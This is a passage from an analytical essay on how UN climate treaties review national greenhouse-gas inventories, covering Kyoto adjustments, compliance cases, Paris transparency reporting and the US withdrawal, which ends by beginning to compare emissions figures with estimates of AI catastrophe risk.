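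Pulles acknowledges that if a state is very close to its target, a scientifically negligible issue can decide whether it has complied. He considers this unlikely and notes that it did not happen in the Kyoto Protocol's first period. A much lower threshold, applied to all the ignored issues together, would avoid most of these problems, and reviewers would still not have to pursue issues as small as the fishing boats.

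### Too few reviewers

The shortage of qualified reviewers is at least as serious as the time reviewers spend on minor issues. The roster has grown, but mostly with people who have not yet passed the exams they need to take part in reviews. In October 2017 it listed 1,147 inventory experts, of whom 519 had passed the required exams. By September 2023, according to the UNFCCC secretariat, it listed 2,535, of whom 529 had passed the exams for annual inventory reviews.

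Many qualified experts turn down invitations, usually because of other work or lack of money:

| Year | Experts invited | Declined | Share declining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 220 | 67 | 30% |
| 2022 | 262 | 96 | 37% |
| 2023 | 181 | 51 | 28% |

In 2023, 127 people served on inventory review teams, and 67 newly trained experts took part. Nineteen Annex I Parties, including France and Russia, supplied no one. Tier 3 estimates are the hardest to check, but no one that year took the secretariat's online course on reviewing complex models and other higher-tier methods.

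Money explains much of the shortage. The secretariat pays travel costs and a daily allowance for experts from developing countries, while rich countries are expected to pay for their own. Neither group is normally paid for its time. Hanle and colleagues describe well-qualified people who dropped out when they left government jobs, and others who "disappear" after the review week and leave colleagues to finish the report. A small group of committed but tired reviewers does much of the work.

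The Paris Agreement has made the problem bigger by extending regular review to developing countries. Hanle and colleagues calculated that if every Party submitted its first report on time, the secretariat would need about three times as many experts as in 2017 and 2018, and 98 review officers instead of about 25. They proposed paying all reviewers, which would cost roughly $4 million a year. They also suggested a standing body of experts to do the preliminary analysis, so that three to five people could review a country instead of the usual five to nine.

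Czechia submitted its first report on 30 December 2024, a day before the deadline. The review team arrived in Prague in March 2026, more than 14 months later. The Czech government received the draft review report on 30 April and commented on 26 May, and the final version is dated 23 June 2026. Czechia's next report was due about six months later.

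## Adjustments: replacing a deficient estimate with a cautious one

Reviewers under the Kyoto Protocol could ask a state to improve a bad estimate and could also propose a replacement, called an adjustment. If a state left out a source or broke the agreed methods, the review team could calculate its own figure, make it deliberately unfavourable to the state and recommend counting it against the state's target. Reviewers under the Paris Agreement can only ask for improvements.

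### What triggered an adjustment

The UNFCCC's 2003 *Technical guidance on methodologies for adjustments under Article 5, paragraph 2* limits adjustments to estimates that are incomplete or inconsistent with the IPCC's guidelines. Reviewers could also start the procedure if a state had not explained an estimate well enough for them to check it, so states could not protect doubtful figures by not disclosing how they had calculated them.

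Reviewers normally adjusted one estimate for a single year, either the base year or the latest year under review, whereas a state that recalculates revises its own figures for the whole series. An adjustment changes the current figure, unlike a reviewer's recommendation, which is a request that compilers improve a later inventory.

Reviewers adjusted an estimate only when an error in it helped the state meet its target. A state benefits from underreporting emissions in a commitment year, meaning a year that its target covers, or from overreporting them in the base year from which the target is calculated. UNFCCC (2020) confirms that reviewers made no adjustments for errors in the other direction. If a state put emissions in the wrong category, reviewers adjusted the figure only if the mistake affected the total counted towards the target.

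### Procedure and deadlines

For an inventory due on 15 April, the timetable was:

| Step | Time allowed | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers send the state a list of problems | 25 weeks from the due date | 7 October |
| The state responds and may revise its estimates | 6 weeks | 18 November |
| Reviewers calculate any adjustments and draft their report | 8 weeks | 13 January |
| The state comments and accepts or rejects each adjustment | 4 weeks | 10 February |

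If the state accepted an adjustment, the secretariat entered the new figure in the database it used to track compliance. If the state refused, the dispute went to the Protocol's Compliance Committee. The committee's facilitative branch gave advice, and its enforcement branch ruled on breaches and on disputed adjustments.

A state could later remove an adjustment for a commitment year by submitting a correct estimate. But according to the UNFCCC's *Kyoto Protocol Reference Manual on Accounting of Emissions and Assigned Amounts* (2017), it could not remove an adjustment for the base year, because its total allowance was fixed once the secretariat had recorded it.

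UNFCCC's *Status of submission and review of the initial reports* (2008) shows that reviewers calculated adjustments in only a few cases during the first Kyoto reviews, which took place mainly in 2007. In all but two of the reports published by May 2008, states had resolved the potential problems, so the Compliance Committee had nothing to decide. This supports premise 2 more directly than anything Pulles could find in successive inventories, because states were responding to specific objections. But some states may only have supplied an explanation, and we can't tell from a count of resolved problems how many tonnes the reviewers corrected.

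### Five ways to calculate a substitute

Reviewers had little time and were not supposed to go looking for new national data. The guidance gave them five methods, in order of preference:

| Method | What reviewers needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tier 1 | Activity data and a default emission factor | Multiply the number of cows by the IPCC's default |
| 2. Extrapolation | Sound estimates for other years | Extend the trend in landfill emissions by a year |
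| 3. Extrapolation with a related statistic | Sound estimates for most years and a closely correlated statistic | Scale emissions from oil production by the number of wells drilled |
| 4. Correlation within the inventory | An estimate for a related gas or source | Estimate methane from burning fuel from the carbon dioxide |
| 5. Average from similar countries | Reviewed data from comparable Annex I Parties | Multiply their average emissions per person by the state's population |

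The order was not rigid. Under the guidance, simple extrapolation was the most suitable method if a state had a sound series with no more than two years missing.

Reviewers were to replace as little of an estimate as possible. If only the emission factor was wrong, they kept the state's activity data. When they needed outside data, they turned to bodies such as the International Energy Agency, but under the guidance they were to prefer international data that countries had originally produced. The substitute could therefore contain the same statistical errors as the state's own estimate.

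### The conservativeness factor

Reviewers then multiplied the substitute by a conservativeness factor:

Adjusted estimate = substitute × conservativeness factor

The factor raised emissions in a commitment year and lowered them in the base year, and its effect was larger for more uncertain estimates:

| Uncertainty range | Assigned band | Factor for a commitment year | Factor for the base year |
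|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | 7% | 1.02 | 0.98 |
| Over 10% to 30% | 20% | 1.06 | 0.94 |
| Over 30% to 50% | 40% | 1.12 | 0.89 |
| Over 50% to 100% | 75% | 1.21 | 0.82 |
| Over 100% | 150% | 1.37 | 0.73 |

The factors are the 75th and 25th percentiles of a lognormal distribution, a lopsided curve that never falls below zero. The following formula reproduces all the factors for commitment years:

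Factor = (1 + U)^(0.674 / 1.96)

U is the assigned uncertainty, written as a fraction. The formula treats the substitute as the median and puts the top of the 95 per cent range at (1 + U) times the median. On a logarithmic scale, the 75th percentile is 0.674 standard deviations above the median and the top of the range is 1.96 above it. For the 40 per cent band, the factor is therefore 1.4 to the power of 0.344 (0.674 divided by 1.96), or 1.12. The base-year factor is 1 divided by this, or 0.89.

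Suppose a state leaves out methane from its cattle's digestion, and reviewers calculate with tier 1 that the missing emissions are 200,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. This source is in the 40 per cent band. For a commitment year, the adjusted estimate is:

200,000 × 1.12 = 224,000 tonnes

For the base year, the adjusted estimate is 200,000 × 0.89, or 178,000 tonnes. If the state had to keep its emissions an average of 5 per cent below the base-year level for five years, the 22,000 tonnes removed from the base-year estimate would reduce its total allowance by 22,000 × 0.95 × 5, or 104,500 tonnes.

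The factor also depended on which part of the calculation was wrong. If the state had used a sound emission factor but miscounted its cattle, reviewers would have replaced only the count and multiplied the new count by 1.02, because livestock numbers are much more certain than emissions per animal.

### Why the rule rewards disclosure

Without adjustments, an omitted source counts as zero, so the state in the example gains 200,000 tonnes by leaving it out. With adjustments, the source counts as 224,000 tonnes, and the state can reduce that by 24,000 by documenting an estimate of 200,000. For methane from coal mines, where the factor is 1.37, the same substitute estimate would count as 274,000 tonnes and the reduction would be 74,000. States therefore had most to gain from improving their data on the least certain sources. Gillenwater (2010), in *The Treaty Compliance Challenge*, describes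 adjustments as an incentive to submit high-quality inventories.

The incentive did not always work, because the adjusted figure was only moderately cautious. If the lognormal curve is right, true emissions have a one in four chance of being higher than the 75th percentile. A state that knew its cattle emitted 260,000 tonnes would do better to stay silent and accept 224,000. Reviewers who thought the standard factor was not cautious enough could use another approach, but they had to justify it and would not normally have the state's private information.

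Confidentiality also made states' estimates harder to check. UNFCCC's *Annual report on the technical review of greenhouse gas inventories* (2011) reports that some states tended to declare more categories confidential without clearly explaining why. Reviewers visiting a country could often see the confidential data, but those working in Bonn found the affected estimates very difficult to check.

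### Slovakia's 14 adjustments

In August 2011, a review team visited Slovakia and found problems with its greenhouse-gas estimates for 2008 and 2009. The team eventually proposed 14 adjustments. According to UNFCCC's *Decision on a disagreement whether to apply adjustments to inventories* (2012), the adjustments would have raised the country's total from 48.2 to 48.6 million tonnes for 2008 and from 43.4 to 43.7 million for 2009, an increase of about 0.8 per cent in each year.

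Nine of the adjustments were for road transport. Slovakia had calculated these emissions with COPERT IV, a computer model of vehicle emissions. When the team asked about the values it had used, Slovakia did not explain them. The team began the adjustment procedure because the calculation was not transparent enough.

The other five were for industrial gases used in foam, fire extinguishers, aerosols and inhalers, and solvents. Slovakia had entered "not occurring" for all of them. The reviewers thought some of these emissions were very likely, since most developed countries have them, including neighbours with economies like Slovakia's.

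Slovakia disagreed with the adjustments, so the enforcement branch held a hearing in Bonn in July 2012. Two experts advised it, one of whom had been on the review team. Slovakia finally explained its road-transport model, and the experts said the nine adjustments were no longer necessary. Slovakia also argued that the other five ignored its national circumstances. The experts replied that reviewers could take such circumstances into account if Slovakia explained them adequately. Slovakia then accepted all five.

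The experts called the sums insignificant and said that Slovakia could have avoided the adjustments by answering the reviewers' questions properly. It took almost eleven months from the start of the review to get an explanation that Slovakia could have given during the visit.

### Losing the right to trade

A state that broke the inventory rules could also lose access to the Kyoto Protocol's carbon market. Each state with a target received a fixed number of emission units, each equal to one tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, and needed enough units to cover its emissions. It could trade units with other states and earn credits from projects abroad only if it met certain conditions, including having a working national system and submitting an inventory of adequate quality.

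The Parties' decision, published by UNFCCC, defines when an inventory fails this test:

- The state submits it more than six weeks late.
- The state leaves out a source that made up at least 7 per cent of its emissions when it last estimated that source in a reviewed inventory.
- Adjustments raise the total by more than 7 per cent in any commitment year.
- The percentage increases for all the reviewed years add up to more than 20.
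- Reviewers adjust the same key category three years in a row and it makes up at least 2 per cent of emissions. The Parties made an exception for states that had asked for help before the commitment period and were receiving it.

Under the fourth test, a state could lose access to the market after five years of adjustments at 4.1 per cent each, even though every year was well below the 7 per cent limit. Slovakia's two increases added up to only 1.6 per cent. These percentages exclude land use. If adjustments in that sector were large, a state could lose the right to issue units for the removals in question, but not its access to the market.

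Only the enforcement branch could suspend a state. A suspended state could not trade units with other states or count credits from projects in developing countries towards its target. To end the suspension, it had to show that it had fixed the problem. It could request a fast review of that problem alone, which was supposed to produce a final report within 11 weeks.

### Greece and the later cases

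Greece was the first state to face this sanction, and the dispute was about staff and organisation. The UNFCCC's *Annual report of the Compliance Committee to the Conference of the Parties* (2008) explains that the Greek environment ministry took over the technical work on the inventory from a contractor in the first half of 2007. The review team visited in April, during the handover. It could not meet the new staff and lacked information about how the old team had passed on its knowledge. The inventory due that month arrived in November. By early 2008, the ministry had given part of the work to another contractor.

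Greece told the enforcement branch that it had made progress and then submitted its next inventory on time. The branch decided that one punctual inventory did not prove that the system would keep working after another handover. On 17 April 2008, 12 days before Greece would have become eligible for the carbon market, the branch voted eight to one to confirm that Greece was in breach and could not take part. Greece submitted a plan in July, and the branch found it inadequate in October. The Climate Litigation Database's *Non-compliance Procedure of Greece Under The Kyoto Protocol* records that Greece gained full access on 13 November, so the decision delayed its entry by about six and a half months.

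UNFCCC's *Questions of Implementation* lists 12 enforcement cases against 11 states. The first eight were against Greece, Canada, Croatia, Bulgaria, Romania, Ukraine, Lithuania and Slovakia, in that order. Six of these mainly concerned national systems. Canada's concerned the registry that tracked its emission units, and the enforcement branch dropped the case in June 2008. Croatia's concerned the calculation of its allowance. The last four cases were against Ukraine again, Monaco, Kazakhstan and Liechtenstein.

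Slovakia's national system was a bigger problem than its 14 adjustments. The reviewers found that the system had weak leadership and relied heavily on outside experts, who obtained data through personal contacts. They also thought Slovakia was using scarce resources on detailed uncertainty analysis when it should have been reconciling its fuel data with national statistics. UNFCCC's *Final decision* (2012) found Slovakia in breach but let it keep its trading rights because its national system was only partly impaired. Slovakia had to submit a plan within three months.

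By the time of the hearing, Slovakia had set up a committee of ministries, hired staff and strengthened its contracts with other institutions. The timing suggests that the review prompted at least some of these changes. If it did, that supports premise 2, and Pulles's comparison of totals would not show it, because a more secure inventory office may not report a different total straight away.

### Small sums and weak sanctions

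The adjustments may not have justified so much work. The secretariat found that calculating them took a lot of time in the 2007 reviews, and that they contributed to late reports again in 2010. An increase of 0.8 per cent is also well within the uncertainty of most national totals, although it could push a state that is close to its target over the limit. But the sums that reached the enforcement branch understate the procedure's effect, because states had already had a chance to correct their estimates.

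Gillenwater argues that the enforcement branch had no real power to coerce a state, since the most it could do about a bad inventory was suspend the state's trading rights. A state that did not want to trade would lose little. Suspension mattered more to Bulgaria, Romania, Ukraine and Lithuania, which had units to sell because their emissions had fallen far below their base-year levels.

States that missed their targets faced a different penalty, which was to make up 1.3 tonnes in the next commitment period for every tonne by which they fell short. Gillenwater pointed out in 2010 that this meant little while governments had not agreed on targets for that period. He also called the compliance system untested. Greece had been through it by then, but its case tested the rules on reporting, not whether the Protocol could make a state cut its emissions.

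Governments could also leave the Protocol. Canada, whose emissions were well above its target, gave notice in December 2011 and left a year later, before anyone could rule on whether it had complied. A state could instead stay in the Protocol without accepting a target for 2013 to 2020, and reviewers could not adjust its inventory for those years. The system therefore put pressure mainly on states that had accepted a target and wanted to remain in the carbon market.

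### What replaced adjustments

The Paris Agreement does not provide for adjustments, and its compliance committee cannot impose penalties. The committee can take up a case on its own initiative if a state fails to submit a required report, but it needs the state's consent to examine persistent flaws in the state's reports. States that trade emission reductions under the Agreement must have submitted their latest inventory report, but the Agreement has no equivalent of the 7 per cent test.

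Slovakia has been reviewed under both systems. Its "not occurring" entries for industrial gases increased the emissions counted against it in 2012, while a similar entry for fishing boats led only to a recommendation in 2025. If a state leaves out a source today, its reported total stays too low until the state itself decides to add it.

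## Measurement before targets: the order of events and who took part

The basic methods for calculating emissions are older than the Kyoto targets, which governments agreed on in December 1997, but the UNFCCC didn't issue its guidance on adjustments until 2003. According to Premise 3, having the figures first helped states to agree on targets and keep them, so it matters which parts of the system already existed when governments met in Kyoto.

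### What existed before Kyoto

The work began before there was a climate treaty, when experts met at the OECD in Paris from 18 to 21 February 1991 to discuss how to estimate emissions. The OECD and the IPCC then collected trial inventories through a joint programme. By the start of 1994 they had nearly 50 from 35 countries, mostly for 1988. Review began in October 1992 with an in-depth study of the first inventories at a workshop in Bracknell, England. By comparing the trial inventories, the programme's staff learned where countries' methods and data differed, which helped them most in designing common reporting tables.

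Governments adopted the UNFCCC in May 1992, while this work was going on. All Parties promised inventories based on "comparable methodologies", which they had not yet agreed on. Developed countries also accepted a loose aim of returning their emissions to 1990 levels. The aim wasn't binding, but it is a problem for premise 3 because governments set it before they had an approved method for checking whether they had met it.

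The Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee's *Methodological issues* (1995) describes the next steps. The committee, made up of governments preparing for the treaty's first conference, decided that Annex I Parties should provisionally use the IPCC's draft guidelines for their first reports. After an extensive review, the IPCC approved a revised version in November 1994, with new tables for hydrofluorocarbons and perfluorocarbons, industrial gases that the Kyoto targets later covered. Countries that used their own method for emissions from fuel were also to repeat the calculation with the IPCC's reference method and explain any significant difference.

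The work was short of money at that point. The IPCC agreed only to a reduced programme for the next 15 months, with no funds for publishing revised guidelines, and expected the treaty's bodies to take over parts of the work. It did revise the guidelines in 1996, and in 1998, the year after the Kyoto Protocol was adopted, it set up the task force that still writes them.

| Date | Step | State of the targets |
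|---|---|---|
| February 1991 | Experts meet at the OECD | None |
| May 1992 | The UNFCCC requires inventories with comparable methods | A non-binding aim for developed countries |
| October 1992 | Workshop on the first trial inventories | The same aim |
| November 1994 | The IPCC approves its first guidelines | The same aim |
| December 1997 | Governments adopt the Kyoto Protocol | Agreed, for 2008 to 2012 |
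| 2000 | Good practice guidance; reviews of individual inventories begin | Agreed, not yet in force |
| 2003 | Technical guidance on adjustments | Agreed, not yet in force |
| December 2015 | Governments adopt the Paris Agreement | Each state sets its own goal |
| December 2018 | Common reporting rules for Paris | The same |
| December 2024 | First reports under those rules fall due | The same |

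### What governments built because of the targets

The Kyoto targets were a year old when the experts in Bonn complained in 1998 that the guidelines had not produced comparable data. Most of the stricter rules came later: the good practice guidance, regular reviews of individual inventories, the requirements for national systems and the adjustments.

States had time to build the system of tables, reviews and corrections because the targets did not apply until 2008. In 1997 a government could accept a 5 per cent cut with only a rough idea of its emissions, because it had a decade to improve the figures before anyone checked them. The dates therefore fit a modest version of premise 3, in which states need a rough common method to agree on targets and a more exact one before the targets take effect, but not a version that requires the whole system to be in place before bargaining can start.

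Targets also drove measurement. A programme that was running out of money in 1994 had a dedicated IPCC body by 1998, most plausibly because governments now had obligations that depended on the numbers.

### Did the figures make the targets possible?

Premise 3 is true only if states had usable figures before Kyoto, the figures were comparable enough for the negotiations, negotiators relied on them, and the agreement would have been weaker or harder to reach without them.

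Developed countries did have figures, and the text of the Protocol shows that negotiators used the inventory methods. The Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee's note lists seven headings for farming, from methane in animals' guts and manure to rice fields and the burning of savannas. The same seven appear in the same order in the annex that defines which emissions the Kyoto targets cover. Without such a list, negotiators would have had to argue over what counted as an emission while also arguing over how much to cut. This is the best evidence for premise 3, although it concerns shared definitions rather than the figures.

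The methods also gave negotiators a way to add up different gases, using global warming potentials. According to the committee's note, these potentials were typically uncertain by 35 per cent in either direction. States still accepted cuts averaging 5 per cent in the combined total. They could do so because everyone used the same fixed potentials, so scientific doubt about a potential could not change whether a state had met its target.

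Developing countries, by contrast, had reported almost nothing, and this affected the most important decision, who should have a target. In the Berlin Mandate of 1995, governments opened the negotiations that led to Kyoto and exempted developing countries from new commitments. They gave as one reason "the fact" that developed countries accounted for the largest share of past and current emissions. Aldy (2014), in *The crucial role of policy surveillance in international climate policy*, points out that the part about current emissions was wrong. In 1993, Subak and colleagues had published estimates for 142 countries, and Aldy calculates from these that developing countries already emitted more than developed ones in 1988.

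Aldy blames the lack of official figures, which left room for rhetoric, but correct estimates had been published two years before the mandate. Governments may not have known about them, or may have preferred the more convenient version. Either way, they agreed on the structure of the Kyoto Protocol without a shared, accurate account of who emitted what. Past emissions and poverty also gave reasonable grounds for the exemption, and better data on current emissions would not have changed that.

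### Percentages, energy statistics and trading

Subak and colleagues' work also supports a rival explanation. Researchers could estimate most countries' emissions before the IPCC had approved any guidelines, because governments already counted coal, oil and cattle for other reasons. In 1997, negotiators would probably have had usable numbers for carbon dioxide from fuel even if the inventory programme had never existed. They would have had much less data on farming, forests and industrial gases.

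The form of the targets is another reason for doubt. Governments negotiated percentage cuts from each state's own base-year emissions, and a constant percentage error in the emission factors does not affect a percentage cut. If a country's factors are 20 per cent too high, so that it emits 100 million tonnes but reports 120 million, a 5 per cent cut in its reported emissions still requires a 5 per cent cut in its actual emissions. The targets therefore required each country's figures to be consistent over time, but not comparable with other countries' figures.

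Trading changes this, because a unit sold by one country lets another emit a tonne. If the country with the inflated factors cuts its real emissions by 10 million tonnes, its inventory shows a cut of 12 million. It can then sell 12 million units, and the buyer can emit 12 million tonnes more. Both countries have complied, yet their combined emissions have risen by 2 million tonnes. The buyer might not mind, but other states would, and so would a seller with an accurate inventory, whose units had to compete with the inflated ones. This helps explain why the Kyoto rules made a country's access to the carbon market depend on the quality of its inventory.

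So trading, more than the targets, required figures that were accurate and comparable between countries. Percentage targets could have worked with cruder figures, though not every kind of target could. Aldy mentions a proposal by the economist Jeffrey Frankel to calculate each country's target with a formula based on income, past emissions and emissions per person. Under such a formula, a country that overstated its emissions per person would get a different target from a neighbour that did not.

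Accurate inventories also did not make the targets demanding. Russia's target was its 1990 emissions level, but its economy had collapsed along with the Soviet Union. Aldy reports that since 1994 its emissions have never been above 60 per cent of the 1990 level, which left Russia with at least 40 spare units for every 100 it received. Its inventory could therefore show that it had met its target even if it had made no effort to cut emissions.

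The record after Kyoto is also discouraging. By Aldy's figures, world emissions grew by 1.2 per cent a year in the decade before the conference (about 13 per cent in total) and 2.8 per cent a year in the decade after it (about 32 per cent). Developing countries, which had no targets, produced a larger share of emissions every year, so this record does not refute premise 3. But it does show that a target can achieve little if the countries whose emissions are growing fastest do not have one.

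The United States signed the Kyoto Protocol but never ratified it, so it never had a binding target under the treaty. It still submitted an inventory almost every year for nearly three decades. The inventories may have affected American climate policy, but they did not lead the country to accept an international limit.

Aldy's best historical parallel for premise 3 comes from arms control. Citing the political scientist James Fearon, he notes that the United States and the Soviet Union did not negotiate seriously over arms limits until satellites let them watch each other in the 1960s. In this case, the means of checking did come before the agreement and probably made it possible. But each side could watch the other without permission, whereas an inventory relies on data supplied by the state being watched.

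### From light duties to one set of rules

Before the Paris Agreement, developing countries reported so rarely that nobody could follow their emissions through official figures. Most had supplied no more than two years of data by 2009. China reported its 1994 emissions in 2004 and did not report for a second year until 2012. By then, according to independent estimates that Aldy cites, it was emitting far more carbon dioxide from fossil fuels than the United States. Experts did not review developing countries' inventories, which did not have to meet the same data standards as those of Annex I Parties.

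Poverty explains only part of this. About 50 countries outside Annex I had higher incomes per person than the poorest Annex I country. Developing countries also reported detailed data every year under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. That treaty covers fewer substances, and they are easier to track than methane from cattle. Its secretariat supplied reporting templates and advice, and its Parties made project funding conditional on adequate reports.

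The Paris rules apply to all parties, but Hanle and Alcobé explain that they allow developing countries flexibility in the scope, frequency and detail of reports, and in the review. A developing country that lacks capacity may report fewer gases and years, end its time series three years before the report instead of two, and discuss uncertainty in words instead of calculating it.

The difference can be large. In a report due in December 2026, a developed country must cover seven gases for each of the 35 years from 1990 to 2024. A country that uses all the flexibility on gases and years could cover three gases for 2020 to 2023, plus the reference year for its climate goal. Both would be following the same rules, and a reader could compare them on carbon dioxide, methane and nitrous oxide for those four years.

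Many developing countries use this flexibility. UNFCCC's *Biennial transparency reports and national inventory reports* summarises the first reports that had arrived by 15 April 2025. According to Sustainability Magazine's *COP30*, 47 of the 66 developing countries that had reported used at least one flexibility provision, particularly for inventory coverage and emissions projections. Reviewers are not allowed to question a country's claim to flexibility, so there is no official count of how many of the 47 needed it.

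### Who has reported

The first biennial transparency reports were due by 31 December 2024. Two months later, 105 Parties had submitted one and 90, all outside Annex I, had not (Pingault and Martius, 2025, *Assessing the first Biennial Transparency Reports submitted to the UNFCCC*). The number of submissions then rose slowly, to 140 by 17 November 2026.

That leaves more than 50 Parties without a first report almost two years after the deadline. Not all of them are in breach, because the least developed countries and small island states may choose whether to report. UNFCCC's *Experience and challenges related to implementing Article 13 of the Paris Agreement* (2026) counts 27 of these countries and states among the 91 developing countries that had reported by June 2026.

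According to the same document, more than 20 countries described each of three problems that make reporting hard. They depend on a handful of trained people and lose much of their expertise when one leaves. They hire foreign consultants for technical work such as compiling the inventory. Their funding comes project by project, often late, so they cannot keep a permanent team. Small island states added that the reporting software suits large emitters better than it suits them.

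Governments wrote these accounts partly to ask for more support, so they had a reason to stress the difficulties. Many also reported that their ministries now share data better, and one plans to use its review results to rely less on flexibility. But if a country loses its compilers between reports, the next team may have to start again, and the figures may be hard to keep consistent from one report to the next.

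The second reports are due on 31 December 2026. By mid-November, reviewers had finished reviewing 112 of the 140 first reports, so 28 countries faced the second deadline without a completed review of their first report. Eighty Parties had taken part in the final stage, where governments publicly question one another.

These figures come from UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft that governments did not adopt at COP31, the yearly climate conference, held in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026. The draft encouraged countries that had missed the first deadline to report as soon as possible and invited all Parties to meet the second. It failed for reasons that had little to do with reporting. According to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026), the EU, Britain and several vulnerable countries rejected the package, which lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels. Chatterjee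 and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the EU, which they report had threatened to walk out.

In a statement on 3 December, *Strengthening climate multilateralism for a new era of delivery* (2026), the UN's climate chief, Simon Stiell, listed several other decisions the conference had adopted, including ones on adaptation and finance, but mentioned none on transparency reports. The deadline still stands because the Parties fixed the two-year cycle in earlier decisions, so countries lost only a political reminder when the text failed.

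### The United States stops reporting

On 15 April 2025 the United States missed the deadline for its yearly inventory. *Trump admin silent as UN deadline passes for reporting GHG emissions* (Chemnick, 2025) describes this as apparently the first time in nearly 30 years. The country had reported throughout Donald Trump's first term. The outgoing Biden administration had completed a draft covering 2023 emissions, but the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) never fully published it.

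The Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, then obtained the finished inventory under the Freedom of Information Act and put it on its website. Lyon (2026), in *The University of Maryland steps up to develop a U.S. Greenhouse Gas*, gives the group's side. According to Lyon, Russia was the only other Annex I Party that failed to meet its obligation, and a year later the EPA did not appear to have started the 2026 inventory.

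On 27 February 2026, the United States gave formal notice that it was leaving the UNFCCC. United Nations' *United States of America* (2026), the official notification to other governments, gives 27 February 2027 as the effective date. The treaty's reporting duties therefore still applied when the United States missed the April 2026 deadline, though this made no practical difference. In 2025, Joe Goffman, a former EPA official, had asked how anyone could tell a formal withdrawal from a decision to ignore the treaty.

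Nobody in the treaty system could fill the gap with an official figure. Even adjustments had applied only to states with a Kyoto target. The inventory system can correct a state that makes mistakes or cuts corners, but a state that decides to stop reporting under the UNFCCC faces no penalty, and other governments can only complain.

Outsiders could still do the calculation. Researchers at the University of Maryland's Center for Global Sustainability used the methods and data behind the EPA's earlier inventories to build a substitute covering every year from 1990 to 2024. Lyon reports that it puts American emissions in 2024 at about 5,300 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, 3.8 per cent less than in 1990 and 0.2 per cent more than in 2023.

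They could do this because the EPA had explained its methods in enough detail for someone else to repeat them. A national total alone would not have been enough to rebuild the inventory. The transparency rules exist mainly for foreign reviewers, but here they also protected the inventory from the US government itself.

The substitute is not a submission under the treaty, so no government has accepted responsibility for the figures, and UNFCCC reviewers will not examine them. It also depends on government data. In 2008 Congress told the EPA to collect emissions data from large industrial sites, and these data have made the inventory more accurate. Chemnick cites a report that the agency planned to exempt sites in all but one of 41 sectors from reporting. Without these data, researchers could continue the series but would have to use cruder methods for some sources, and errors would grow with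 time.

Trade creates some pressure to keep measuring. From 2027, gas sold to the European Union must meet methane standards that depend on sound monitoring. If the United States dropped its reporting rules, American exporters would find it harder to show that their gas qualifies, so they may want good data even if their government does not.

Other researchers already calculate emissions for every country with methods based on the IPCC's. The European Commission's *GHG emissions of all world countries* (2026), which presents the latest results from the EDGAR database, estimates that the world emitted 54.1 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent in 2025, excluding land use. This partly answers Aldy's complaint that the UNFCCC did not publish a global total.

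The American withdrawal may also affect the rules. The United States plans to leave the IPCC as well, according to Carbon Brief's *What Trump’s US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean for climate*, and would then lose its say over the methods. Resources' *America’s Great Global Governance Withdrawal Risks Global Climate Action* says the country has long been a power broker on transparency, and that decisions made without it could make it less willing to return.

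### Whether transparency changes what states do

Aldy thinks it does, or at least that cooperation needs it. States gain if everyone cuts emissions, but each gains more if the others cut and it does not. A government that cannot see what others are doing has reason to suspect that they are not cutting. When governments can see each other's efforts, they can match them, and those that cheat risk their reputations. Because climate talks are repeated, states can also use the results of one round to decide what to offer in the next.

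His evidence comes mostly from other institutions. The International Monetary Fund, the OECD and the World Trade Organization use permanent staff to examine their members' policies, and members then question one another about the findings. These bodies also have good records of compliance. But governments may accept close scrutiny in areas where they already want to cooperate, so the scrutiny may be as much a result of cooperation as a cause of it.

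Aldy also shows what can happen without a common assessment. Before the Copenhagen conference in 2009, China offered to cut its carbon dioxide emissions per unit of economic output by 40 to 45 per cent by 2020, but it wasn't clear how it would measure output. Suppose emissions rise by 50 per cent while real output doubles and prices rise by half. Emissions per unit of real output fall by 25 per cent, so China misses its goal. But output in current prices triples, so by that measure emissions per unit fall by 50 per cent and China exceeds its goal. Only the largest governments had the staff to work out what such offers meant, which put smaller ones at a disadvantage.

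An inventory would not have settled that question, because the ambiguity was about economic output. Aldy argues that emissions are a poor guide to effort, as Russia's case shows, and that reviewers should also examine policies and their costs. His paper therefore supports the general idea behind premise 3 better than it supports the system states have now.

Several political scientists are more doubtful. Aarti Gupta and Harro van Asselt, in *Transparency in multilateral climate politics* (2019), argue that reporting rules often reflect existing conflicts over who owes what to whom, instead of resolving them. The history of developing countries' light reporting duties fits this well. Romain Weikmans, van Asselt and Timmons Roberts (2020) doubted that the Paris reporting rules would do much to make national goals more ambitious. The rules bar reviewers from judging whether a goal is adequate,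 so pressure for a stronger one has to come from other governments, campaigners or voters who read the reports.

The Center for Global Sustainability's *The Quiet Success of the Paris Agreement Enhanced Transparency Framework* calls the first round of reports a solid start and the expert reviews constructive, but it finds that the public stage drew far less attention from governments and civil society than its designers envisioned. This is a problem for Aldy's argument in particular, because a bad report can damage a government's reputation only if someone notices it.

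The draft decision from Antalya credits the Paris Agreement with greater progress. It compares some earlier projections of more than 4°C of warming with the roughly 2.6°C expected if countries fully carry out their current plans. Reporting can't explain much of that change, because countries made many of their pledges before the first transparency reports existed. Under the Paris Agreement, countries set goals nine years before common measurement began. More Parties have still announced new climate goals (167) than have submitted a first report on their emissions (140).

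Neither side has evidence that would settle the matter, such as a comparison of similar states that did and did not have to report. The years before 2024 might allow a rough comparison, because some countries outside Annex I were as rich as countries inside it but had much lighter reporting duties. Researchers could check whether the countries with stricter reporting later adopted stronger policies. They would have to account for the Kyoto targets that many of those countries had also accepted, since the targets could have changed policies on their own.

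## Past flows and forecasts: two kinds of quantity

Premise 4 holds that the risk of catastrophe from AI is enough like emissions for the same devices to work. Compilers calculate most of the figures in an emissions inventory rather than measuring them. For example, nobody has ever measured the methane from a whole country's dairy cows. The objection that emissions are measured, while risks are only estimated, is therefore wrong about emissions.

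But those cows did give off a definite amount of methane last year. Once governments have settled the definitions, such as which land counts as managed, a past flow has a true value, and better data can bring an estimate closer to it. An AI risk estimate has no such value to approach. If a government puts the chance of a catastrophe in the next ten years at 5 per cent, whether or not it happens won't show that 5 per cent was right. The government may also act on its estimate and prevent the event.

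### Five tests

The difference affects what people can do with each number. A forecast of a country's emissions is an intermediate case:

| Test | Last year's emissions | Emissions in 2035 | Chance of an AI catastrophe by 2035 |
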